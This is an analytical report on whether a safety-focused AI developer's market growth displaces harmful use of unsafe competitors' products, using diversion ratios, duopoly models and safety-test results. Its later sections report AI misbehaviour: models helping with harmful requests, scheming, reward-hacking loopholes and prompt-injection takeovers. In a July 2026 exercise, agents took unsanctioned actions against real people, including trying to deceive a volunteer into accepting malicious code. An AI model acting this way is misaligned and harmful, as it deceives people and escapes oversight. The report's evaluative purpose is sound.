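# Whether a responsible AI developer's market share reduces harm from unsafe competitors' products

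## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much harm their products do. For example, some chatbots will write a fraudulent email when asked, and some companies sell models that are good at breaking into computers without checking who the customers are. A more careful developer may hope that its commercial success makes the world safer by keeping customers away from less careful companies. Whether it does depends a great deal on where its customers come from.

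Suppose a woman cancels her subscription to a chatbot with weak safeguards and subscribes to one with strong safeguards. Safeguards here are any measures that lower a product's harm, such as refusals, filters, access checks, monitoring, and security. A man who has never used AI subscribes to the same well-guarded chatbot. Its developer gains two subscribers, but only the woman's switch reduces use of the unsafe product. The man's use is new, and unless the well-guarded chatbot is perfectly harmless, his use adds a little harm, whatever good he also gets from it.

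### The hopeful claim and the sceptical one

The hopeful claim starts from the premise that people will use AI no matter who sells it. If so, some company will serve nearly every buyer, and a careful developer can change only which company that is. If its product is also the best available, or the cheapest for its quality, buyers will switch to it even if they don't care about safety, and they will get its safeguards with the purchase. The unsafe product then loses customers without a ban, which leaves its maker with less money to build the next one.

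This is a stronger claim than the one a developer may put in writing. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic intends for its Claude models, the company calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier, working on the most capable systems, than to leave that work to others. Anthropic argues that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes a spokesperson on a related hope, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. None of these claims implies that a sale of Claude replaces a sale of something worse. Research and influence might justify growth even if no customer ever switched, but showing that would require evidence beyond a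 market-share figure.

The sceptic doubts that the responsible developer's customers would otherwise have used unsafe products. In a young market, much of the growth may come from first-time users and new tasks, which does not reduce unsafe use. Another strong competitor also gives every rival a reason to hurry. The worst products keep their buyers, because those buyers want what the responsible developer refuses to sell. Even if nine-tenths of the market had good safeguards, most of the harm could still come from the remaining tenth.

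*Don't rely on a race to the top*, a LessWrong forum post, accepts that competition brings some safety improvements, but distinguishes pressure to be safer from an assurance that nobody acts unsafely. Its example is Meta, which published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of hurrying AI development as early as 2023, when it described a "difficult trade-off" in *Core views on AI safety*. The company thought that safety research needed large models, but did not want such research to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build more capable ones) and reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company with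 such a plan presumably adds to the pressure on its rivals, however good its safeguards.

The two claims can both be true. A careful developer might replace a good deal of unsafe use among office workers and none among fraudsters. Most of the disagreement is then about how many customers of each sort there are and how much of the harm comes from each.

### Definitions

In this report, a developer is *responsible* if its product causes less harm per use than its rivals' products do. *Harm per use* is the expected harm, to users and everyone else, from one unit of use, such as a conversation or an hour of work by an automated agent. Expected harm is harm weighted by its probability. If one conversation in 10,000 leads to a $1,000 loss and the rest do no harm, the harm per use is ten cents.

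An *unsafe product* is an AI product that causes more harm per use than the responsible developer's. Its safeguards may be weak, as with a general chatbot that users can easily talk into writing malware, or it may be sold for a hazardous function, as with an app for making nude pictures of real people without their consent. Better filters would improve the chatbot but would block the function the app is sold for.

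A *substitute* is a product that a buyer will take in place of another when price, quality or availability changes. Whether two products are substitutes depends on the buyer as well as the products. Two chatbots may do equally well on every test of ability, but a person who wants something only one of them will do won't accept the other.

An *externality* is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The target of a fraudulent email written by a chatbot bears one, because he did not buy the chatbot and had no say in which one the fraudster used.

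*Total harm* is the harm from all developers' products together, compared with what would have happened otherwise. It covers many kinds of harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on the labour market. Harm from fraud is easy to attribute to individual uses, but effects on the labour market are harder to attribute this way because they come from millions of uses together.

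### Why "responsible" is a stipulation

The definition of a responsible developer is comparative, so it is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "responsible". In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set an absolute standard, under which a company has developed a system responsibly if most people would consider the risks tolerable, given how severe the harms could be, and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. A developer can do less harm per use than every rival and still fail that test. Mowshowitz makes much the same point about one company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that it can be "the best given the alternatives" and still fall short of what the situation requires.

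It is also not settled that any particular company meets even the comparative standard. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most responsible AI developer, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at its rival OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was reporting other people's opinions, and neither his remark nor the company's description of itself measures how responsible it is. The company is more guarded in its prospectus than in its public image. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) notes that it told investors it could not assure them it would achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. The company has also said that its technology has occasionally gotten into other companies' systems, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* (*The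 Straits Times*).

Better measurement would help, but Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that even people who understand the technical details may find a system's safety and social impact extremely hard to measure. More recently, Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers can miss dangerous capabilities before release.

It is therefore simpler to assume that some developer does cause less harm per use, and to ask whether its growth reduces total harm. Even then, its growth can fail to reduce total harm for reasons unrelated to the developer's sincerity.

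### A share is a ratio and harm is a quantity

A company's market share is its sales divided by everybody's sales. It can rise because rivals sell less, or because the company sells more to people who bought nothing before. Only the first of these reduces unsafe use. Some invented figures, in millions of uses a year, make the difference plain:

| | Unsafe product | Responsible developer | Responsible developer's share |
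|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| This year | 80 | 120 | 60% |
| This year, had the responsible developer not grown | 130 | 20 | 13% |

Since last year, the responsible developer's share has tripled and total use has doubled, while unsafe use has not changed. If the well-guarded product does any harm, total harm has risen, and the sceptic seems to be right.

The right comparison is with the bottom row, which gives what would have happened this year without the growth, rather than with last year. Compared with that row, the growth prevented 50 million unsafe uses and added 100 million well-guarded ones. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how much less harm each well-guarded use does. Comparing with last year can also make growth look more beneficial than it was. Suppose unsafe use had fallen from 80 million to 60 million because a regulator shut down a popular service.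 A responsible developer that grew in the same year might take credit for the fall, even though it would have happened without that growth.

Nobody observes the bottom row, so it has to be estimated, and much of the dispute about market share comes from different guesses about it. Claims about influence face the same difficulty. Several of Anthropic's rivals have adopted safety frameworks similar to its own, but Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that this does not prove Anthropic caused them to, since regulators pressuring all the companies at once could also explain it.

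The difference between share and quantity matters more when a market is growing fast, as the AI market is. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 700 million or more people use leading AI systems every week. They put usage at over half the population in some countries but probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so many first-time users are still to come. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. That growth could have come from almost any mix of customers switching from competitors and customers new to AI. The company's prospectus offers weak evidence about the mix. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage describing individual users who "seed adoption" at work,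 first in their teams and then across the organisation. This could describe firms changing supplier, but it fits firms starting to use AI more widely at least as well.

### Entering, growing and refusing

People who argue about whether a careful company should "compete" often run together three decisions, each of which needs its own comparison.

A company first decides whether to enter the market. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and prioritized safety research over public release. By its own account, it began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. To judge a company's entry, one has to imagine the industry without it. Its researchers would work elsewhere or not on AI at all, its investors' money would be in other firms, and its rivals might be under less pressure to hurry.

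Once the company is in the market, it decides how hard to grow. The comparison is then between the next customer using its product and using whatever they would have chosen otherwise. Growing may be right even if entering was a mistake. If entering sped up the whole industry, that harm is already done, but winning a customer from an unsafe rival may still reduce future harm. Likewise, a good decision to enter doesn't mean that every later sale reduces harm.

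Anthropic also limits what it sells and to whom. In April 2026 it restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for cybersecurity work because of what the model could do. According to Financial Express's account of the prospectus, the US administration moved to restrict Anthropic's government business after the company opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, chief executive Dario Amodei also counts the policy of not selling to firms based in China among the company's costly decisions. A refusal costs the company sales whether or not the buyer finds another supplier, but it reduces harm only to the extent that the buyer goes without or ends up with something less dangerous.

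An argument for one of these decisions may not support another. The argument that powerful AI is coming regardless gives a careful company a reason to be at the frontier, but the company could be there with a tenth of the market. Mowshowitz lists Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place" among the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company. Even if the comment is right about capability, a company can have the most capable model without leading in sales, or the reverse.

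### Which safety the market pays for

A responsible developer that hopes to grow because it is safer needs buyers who will pay for safety. Askell and colleagues explain when they will. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper; Askell later became the primary author of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Their argument comes from the law and economics of product safety. Suppose that a company knows how dangerous its product is and that buyers know too, either before they buy or from the harms they see afterwards. Buyers who prefer safety will refuse the dangerous product or pay less for it. The company also risks its reputation, lawsuits and burdensome regulation. If it looks far enough ahead, it will spend money on safety for the sake of profit alone. (The paper treats companies as purely profit-seeking in order to study a bad case, and its authors say they do not find that picture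 plausible.)

The argument fails where buyers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and most buyers of an AI system cannot inspect its neural network either. They can wait to see which products fail, but that is a poor way to learn about irreversible failures.

It also fails where the harm is an externality, even if buyers are well informed. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the driver, who therefore has a reason to pay for better ones. They also endanger pedestrians, who are not customers, so their safety affects the sale only to the extent that the driver cares about it or the law makes someone pay. We should therefore expect companies to spend less on preventing such harm than the damage to society warrants. In AI,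 the person harmed is often not the buyer. A court system may buy software that estimates whether an accused person is likely to reoffend, and the accused is harmed if the software is biased. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, spread so widely that it may be hard to hold any one company liable. A disaster could also cause more damage than the company or its insurer could pay for.

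Liability law and regulation can make the seller bear some of these costs, which the paper gives as the reason drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety. For AI, these measures were still limited in early 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found that most risk-management initiatives were voluntary and only a few jurisdictions were making some practices legally required.

These arguments are theoretical and don't estimate how large the effects are. They do imply that "safety" includes at least reliability for the customer and protection of third parties, which sell very differently. A business will pay for a coding assistant that does not delete its files. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help another customer defraud a stranger, and the customer planning the fraud would pay to have the refusal removed. *Don't rely on a race to the top* credits competition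 with creating pressure for reliability, because unreliable models upset customers and companies hurry to fix them. So a developer may lead the market on reliability while protecting third parties no better than its rivals do, and one that protects third parties very well may earn almost nothing for it.

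## When the responsible developer's sales displace unsafe use

Even if few buyers will pay for its safeguards, a responsible developer may grow because its product is cheaper or better. Whether total harm falls then depends on what the new customers would have used otherwise. Competition regulators need nearly the same information when they review a merger, because a merger is more likely to raise prices if the two companies were competing for the same customers. Economists use the diversion ratio to measure this.

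### The diversion ratio and the break-even

*Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines the diversion ratio as the fraction of buyers leaving a product after a price rise who switch to a particular rival. A price cut gives the same measure in reverse. If a responsible developer cuts its price and sells 100 more uses, and 30 of them replace uses of an unsafe product, the diversion ratio is 30%. The other 70 come from other rivals or from people who would have gone without, an option economists call the outside good.

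Write D for the diversion ratio. One added use of the responsible product brings its own harm and removes D uses of the unsafe product, so:

change in total harm = responsible harm per use − (D × unsafe harm per use)

The diversion ratio is the share of the responsible product's added uses that replace uses of the unsafe product. Total harm falls only if this ratio is greater than the responsible product's harm per use divided by the unsafe product's. If those harms are 1 and 5, the diversion ratio must exceed 20%. At 30%, 100 added uses cause 100 units of harm and prevent 150. At 10%, they cause 100 and prevent only 50.

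The share of added sales that a responsible developer must take from an unsafe rival to break even on harm depends on how much safer its product is. A perfectly harmless product would reduce total harm if it displaced any unsafe use at all. If the product caused 4 units of harm per sale and the rival's caused 5, 80% of the added sales would have to come from the rival to break even. A developer that is only slightly more careful than its competitors therefore has a weak claim to be reducing harm when it brings new people into the market.

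With several rivals, the same calculation includes the harm avoided from each. Suppose the responsible developer's product causes 1 unit of harm per use and gains 100 uses. Of these, 10 replace a product with a harm of 5 per use, 40 replace one with a harm of 2, and 50 are new. The added uses cause 100 units of harm and prevent 50 + 80 = 130, so total harm falls by 30, even though only 10% of the added uses come from the worst product. Uses taken from an equally careful competitor don't change total harm.

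### Why market share is a poor guide

Keep the harms of 1 and 5, and suppose that each user makes one use a year:

| | Responsible users | Unsafe users | Responsible share | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 80 | 20% | 420 |
| Second year | 80 | 120 | 40% | 680 |

The responsible developer's market share has doubled to 40% and total harm has risen by more than half, but its growth may still have reduced harm. The effect depends on what its 60 new users would otherwise have done, which the market share doesn't show. If all of them would have used the unsafe product, total harm without the growth would have been 920 units, so the growth prevented 240. If none would have, total harm would have been 620, so the growth added 60.

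People sometimes estimate diversion from market shares when they have nothing better. Conlon and Mortimer mention that competition authorities are perceived to assume that buyers who leave a product switch to the others in proportion to those products' shares. In the first year above, the unsafe product has all of the remaining market, so this method gives a diversion ratio of 100%, which is too high if some of the new customers would otherwise have gone without AI. Vassallo, in *The Use of Proportional Market Shares as Estimates of Diversion Ratios*, finds that such estimates are significantly too high unless the analyst adjusts them for buyers who leave the market altogether.

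The adjustment can be large. Suppose another 100 people used neither product in the first year. Then 80 of the 180 people who didn't use the responsible product used the unsafe one, so the estimate drops from 100% to 44%. Even this figure assumes that the people who later adopt the responsible product are typical of everyone who hasn't yet done so, which may not be true. If most of them are office workers trying AI for the first time, the true ratio could be far below 44%, and perhaps below the break-even.

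### Different ways of growing bring in different buyers

The diversion ratio between two products can depend on why buyers leave the first one. Conlon and Mortimer show that each buyer's ranking of the alternatives stays the same whatever the reason for leaving, but different changes move different buyers. A price change moves mostly people who care about price, while a change in quality may move others. If the product disappears, everyone who bought it has to do something else. The diversion ratio is an average over the buyers who leave, so it can differ a good deal between these cases. In the car-market data they use as an example, the share of departing buyers who would buy no car at all is around 30% lower when their chosen car is unavailable than when its price changes slightly.

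If AI buyers resemble car buyers, entering a market and growing in it may have different effects on unsafe use. The effect of a responsible developer's presence depends on what all its current customers would do if its product vanished. To judge a price cut, one needs to know what the people it attracts would otherwise do, and they may be more likely than existing customers to use no AI product at all. A developer could therefore be right that most of its customers would otherwise use something worse, but wrong to infer that its next discount will do much good.

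It is also easier to survey people about a product's disappearance than about a small price rise. Conlon and Mortimer quote the British competition authority, which explains that it asks shoppers where they would go if the store closed because few would switch over a small price rise. Habit makes diversion even harder to measure, since some customers stay with a product only because switching is a nuisance. Qiu, Sawada and Sheu (2022), in *Win/Loss Data, Consumer Switching Costs*, an abstract from the US Justice Department, propose addressing this problem with companies' records of customers won and lost, together with market shares from two periods.

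### A market with two firms

So far the diversion ratio has been a number taken from outside. It also depends on what the unsafe seller does when it starts to lose customers, and a small model shows how much. One firm sells a responsible product and the other an unsafe one. Let R be the quantity of responsible uses and U the quantity of unsafe uses. The prices at which the two firms can sell these quantities are:

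responsible price = 1 − R − gU

unsafe price = 1 − U − gR

Each firm has to lower its price to sell more, and its sales also lower the price the other firm can get. The number g, between 0 and 1, measures how readily buyers will substitute one product for the other. At 0 the products don't compete, and at 1 buyers see no difference between them.

Economists have used this kind of demand for decades because it gives exact formulas. Choné and Linnemer (2020), in *Linear demand systems for differentiated goods*, trace it to the early 1960s, when Martin Shubik and Richard Levitan were building a business game on IBM computers.

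Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies this model to companies that build products on the same language model, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Any number of companies can compete in his version, and each chooses how much to sell. If *m* companies compete and costs are zero, his formula gives sales of 1/(2 + g(m − 1)) each. Tsoy studies how much these companies spend on safety. His main analysis assumes they all have the same costs and leaves out catastrophic risks, and his main welfare measure does not directly count harm to consumers from accidents. Only his description of demand and competition applies to the question here, and his use of it is not evidence that real demand for AI is linear.

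Suppose the responsible firm sells one more unit and the unsafe seller keeps its price the same. The added unit lowers the right-hand side of the unsafe price equation by g, so unsafe sales must fall by g to keep the price unchanged, which makes the diversion ratio g.

A seller that is losing customers will usually do something about it, however. The unsafe firm's profit, with zero costs, is its quantity times its price, or U(1 − U − gR). If it takes the responsible firm's quantity as given, it earns most by selling:

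U = (1 − gR)/2

Each added responsible unit now lowers unsafe sales by only g/2. It also lowers the unsafe product's price by g/2, which lets the unsafe firm keep half of the sales it would have lost if it had kept its price unchanged. Some buyers who would have switched stay with the unsafe product because of the lower price.

### The effect of entry on total harm

Let the unsafe product do 1 unit of harm per use and the responsible product 0.2, so that the break-even is again 20%. Before the responsible firm enters, the unsafe firm is a monopolist. It sells 0.5 at a price of 0.5, and total harm is 0.5. After entry, each firm sells 1/(2 + g):

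| | Unsafe sales | Responsible sales | Total harm | Change from monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe monopoly | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | |
| Entry, g = 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.429 | −14% |
| Entry, g = 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Entry, g = 0.2 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.545 | +9% |

The responsible firm has half the market in all three cases, but total harm falls in one, stays the same in another and rises in the third. When g is 0.8, buyers are quite willing to switch products and the diversion ratio is 40%, twice the break-even of 20%, so total harm falls. When g is 0.2, the diversion ratio is 10% and total harm rises, because most of the responsible firm's sales are additional use, and the small harms from that use add up to more than the harm avoided by reducing unsafe use.

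The unsafe seller's price cut makes a considerable difference. If it had kept its price at 0.5 when g is 0.2, the diversion ratio would have been exactly the break-even ratio of 20%, and total harm would not have changed.

The hopeful claim was also about money, and the model supports that part better. The unsafe firm sells less and gets less for each sale, so its profit falls further than its sales do. With g at 0.8, entry reduces its sales by 29% and its profit by 49%. Even with g at 0.2, where total harm rises, its profit falls by 17%. If less profit now means a less capable unsafe product later, entry could reduce harm in the long run even where it adds harm at first. But the model covers only one period, so it cannot show whether a less profitable rival would spend less on capability or on safeguards.

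### If the firms compete on price

These results assume that each firm chooses a quantity and the market determines the price. If firms instead choose prices and serve everyone who wants to buy, the same demand equations give a much worse result. After entry, each firm charges (1 − g)/(2 − g) and sells 1/((2 − g)(1 + g)). When g is 0.8, the unsafe firm's price drops from 0.50 to 0.17, and it still sells 0.463, only slightly less than before. Total harm rises 11% to 0.556, whereas it fell 14% when firms chose quantities.

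Close substitutes lead to a price war. When the responsible firm enters, the unsafe firm cuts its price enough to keep most of its sales, and people who had found AI too expensive start buying too. Averaged over the whole entry, diversion is g(1 − g)/2, which is 8% when g is 0.8 and at most 12.5% for any g. A responsible product that does a fifth of the unsafe one's harm therefore always raises total harm when it enters this market. It would have to do less than an eighth of the harm to have any chance of lowering the total.

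The choice between quantities and prices therefore matters as much as the choice of g. Some theory favours quantities. Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, model two firms that each commit in advance to a price or a quantity. If the products are substitutes, each firm does better by committing to a quantity, whatever the other does. Häckner (2000), in *A Note on Price and Quantity Competition in Differentiated Oligopolies*, warns that such results are sensitive to the number of firms. With more than two, a firm with a high-quality product may earn more when all firms compete on price.

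*Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, by Kreps and Scheinkman, gives a reason closer to the AI industry. In its model, two firms with identical products build capacity, see what the other has built, and then compete on price. Under mild assumptions about demand, they sell the same amounts at the same price as if they had simply chosen quantities, because neither builds enough capacity to make an all-out price war worthwhile. AI companies also need to arrange for chips and data centres before they can serve customers, so the quantity-setting version is a reasonable starting point. It fits less well if a company has plenty of spare capacity or can quickly move chips from training new models to serving customers. Kreps and Scheinkman thought it "witless to argue in the abstract" about which kind of competition is correct, because the answer depends on the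 details of the market. The 14% fall is best read as what can happen when capacity is tight enough to prevent a price war.

### What the model leaves out

If both firms had the same positive cost per use, every quantity would shrink by the same proportion, and the percentages in the table would stay the same.

Quality is a more serious omission, since a responsible developer may hope to win by making a better product. If buyers will pay up to 1.2 for its product and only up to 1 for the unsafe one, the responsible firm gets more than half the market in the quantity-setting version, and its entry changes harm by more, in the same direction as before. Harm falls by 19% instead of 14% when g is 0.8, and rises by 11% instead of 9% when g is 0.2. Better quality brings more sales, but each sale still displaces only g/2 unsafe uses. To raise this diversion ratio, the developer would have to make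 its product a closer substitute for what unsafe users have now.

The number of rivals also matters. Under Tsoy's formula for any number of firms, if there are four unsafe firms and g is 0.2, adding one responsible firm reduces total harm by about 2.5%, whereas adding it against a single unsafe firm raised harm by 9%. The newcomer takes a little business from each of the four, and their combined losses equal 31% of its sales. A responsible developer therefore does more good, relative to its size, in a market that unsafe products already serve well. If it is the first to serve a new kind of use, there is no unsafe use for it to displace.

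The model counts uses, not users, and many people can use more than one AI product. Someone who subscribes to the responsible product may keep an unsafe one. If she moves half her work to the responsible product, its developer gains a whole customer while the unsafe seller loses only half of her use. A diversion ratio based on subscriber numbers could therefore be badly wrong in either direction. The products may also increase each other's sales. A programmer might do most of a job with the responsible product and use an unsafe one for the step that the responsible one refuses. If he would not have attempted the job without the responsible product, growth in responsible use raises unsafe use, and g would be negative in the model.

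### Price and capacity as levers

A responsible developer that wants more users can charge less than the price that would earn it the most. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask how far a socially minded AI company should go in that direction. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) They start from Lerner's rule, a standard result about pricing. A company that wants only profit should set its margin as follows:

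(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and the elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. For a company with social aims, Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 on the right with a number M. If M is 1, the company behaves like any other, and if M is 0, it sells at marginal cost. M is lower if the company wants to give more people access, and higher, possibly above 1 for a while, if it wants to spare workers a sudden disruption. Concern about inequality can raise or lower M, depending on whether the AI competes with poorer or richer workers.

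*The Price of Intelligence* (draft, September 2025) applies the pricing rule to American data for 525 occupations, imagining an AI that does each job at half the cost of a worker. It assumes that consumer demand has an elasticity of 3. A company that cares only about profit would at first charge about 32% above its costs, rising to 50% in the long run, once workers have moved to other jobs and no longer compete with the AI. A company that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy would charge about 15% above its costs at first and 20% in the long run. For something that costs $1 to supply, the long-run price would be $1.20 instead of $1.50, and at that elasticity people would use nearly twice as much.

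Lehr and Restrepo conclude that an AI company with a lot of market power should refrain from exploiting it, except perhaps in the very short run. Their reason is the benefit of wider access, which has little to do with displacing worse AI. The company in their main model has no AI competitors, so its added sales cannot displace an unsafe product. They also leave out existential risk and wider social risks, and say that their conclusions apply only to AI that is well aligned or narrow. If each use does even a little harm and none of it replaces unsafe use, doubling use doubles the harm.

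When they add competing AI suppliers, the argument from access gets weaker. Competition has already brought prices near cost, so there is less to gain from going lower. A responsible developer in a competitive market therefore needs another reason to cut its price, and displacement could be that reason. The pricing rule can accommodate it if the developer counts the net harm of each added use as part of its cost. Suppose that one use costs $1 to supply and that the elasticity is 3, which makes the profit-maximising price $1.50. Let a responsible use do 10 cents of harm and an unsafe use 50 cents:

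| Diversion ratio | Net harm of one added use | Cost including harm | Best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 cents | $1.10 | $1.65 |
| 20% | 0 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| 60% | −20 cents | $0.80 | $1.20 |

The same concern for harm should lead the developer to offer a discount if most of its added sales replace unsafe use and to charge extra if none do. The relevant proportion of sales replacing unsafe use is the one among people a lower price would attract, who may differ from its current customers.

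A lower price attracts more use only if the developer has the capacity to serve it. Suppose that in the two-firm model, where cost is zero, the responsible firm builds enough to sell at cost and the unsafe firm responds by choosing its most profitable quantity. With g at 0.8, total harm is 35% lower than under the unsafe monopoly, compared with 14% lower when the responsible firm maximises its profit. With g at 0.2, harm is 18% higher, compared with 9% higher. Giving up all its profit roughly doubles the responsible firm's effect, whether that effect is to reduce harm or increase it, and leaves the firm nothing to spend on research.

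The timing of the responsible developer's expansion also matters, because an unsafe seller that has already built its data centres has a strong incentive to keep them fully used. In Kreps and Scheinkman's model, when neither firm has overbuilt, both set prices at which they sell everything they can produce. If the responsible developer then adds capacity, prices fall but the rival's output doesn't, so the diversion ratio is zero at first. Unsafe use falls only later, if the rival responds to the lower prices by building less than it had planned. A responsible developer that expands quickly may therefore add to total harm for some time before it displaces any unsafe use. It has a better chance of displacing that use if its rivals learn of its plans before they commit to their own.

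## How much harm each product causes and how harms add up

Several earlier examples assumed that an unsafe use does five times as much harm as a responsible one, which put the break-even diversion ratio at 20%. Nobody has measured how much more harm an unsafe use actually does. Researchers have tested different companies' models, and the results give some idea of which products are worse and in what ways, but the tests do not measure harm to real people.

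### Comparisons across developers

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests, which compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A program based on Claude played the users, developing 250 starting prompts into long conversations. Claude Opus 4 then scored the results, in most cases without being told which model was being tested. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

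OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best public models, or better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3, so on misuse o3 was closer to this Anthropic model than to OpenAI's own GPT-4.1. The order was different for encouraging a user's delusions, which was especially common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. A customer who switched from o3 to Opus 4 might therefore have gained nothing in safety.

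OpenAI (2025) published the other half of the test the same day. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the highest and lowest rates of scheming (deceiving people to pursue a hidden aim) both came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

These scores can't go into the break-even formula. Bowman and colleagues looked for the worst things a model might do in unusual simulated situations, and did not measure how often such situations arise. Both companies relaxed some of their filters for the tests, so customers of the finished products may see different behaviour. Bowman and colleagues also warn that the absolute scores mean nothing, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of prompts. A score of 4 therefore doesn't imply twice the harm of a score of 2. The models are also old, as OpenAI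 had already released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave seven outside experts evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026. Many of the indicators concern governance, published policies or plans for future systems. These may matter a great deal later on, but they say little about the harm in a conversation today. The index also reports several sets of safety tests, and three of them give a rather different picture from the grades:

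| Company | Overall grade | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety tests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | C | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| xAI | F | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
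| Mistral | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

Meta, the ninth company, got a D+ but has no scores on these tests. HELM Safety combines five tests of bias and of responses to harmful requests. AIR-Bench measures the share of 5,694 harmful requests that a model properly refuses. The Center for AI Safety's six tests cover honesty and overconfidence as well as misuse.

Mistral comes last on all three, but each has a different leader, and two of the leaders have an overall grade of D−. On AIR-Bench, Z.ai's model fails to refuse 6% of requests and Anthropic's Claude fails to refuse 14%. This doesn't mean that Claude does more than twice as much harm per use. Z.ai publishes its model's parameters with no protection against tampering, so anyone can make a copy that refuses much less. The test also consists entirely of harmful requests, which are presumably a small part of ordinary use. Estimating harm per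 use from a refusal rate would require knowing how often people make such requests and how much damage the answers do.

The institute calls the test scores a floor because they leave out wrongful deaths, self-harm and the loss of users' independence of mind. Refusal tests also don't measure harm from uses a company has agreed to. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school that killed many civilians. A few uses of that kind could do more harm than all of a company's refusals prevent.

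Newer tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, show larger gaps between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. One test measured how often agents exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Another test measured how often attackers could take control of an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads. They succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, and most often against an open-weight model from Nvidia, at 94.3%.

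A single ratio such as 1 to 5 is therefore a simplification, because a developer may do much better than a competitor on one harm and the same or worse on another. The break-even diversion ratio will vary from harm to harm. The tests support a cautious ranking at the extremes, where a few products do badly on nearly everything. They do not show which of the leading companies does the least harm per use, or by how much.

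### The incidents of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 in which some of the agents acted against real people and organisations without anyone having told them to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks:

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
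|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in fifty if the two models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, but the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. The results are a reason to worry about Mythos 5, but weak evidence that it is seven times worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

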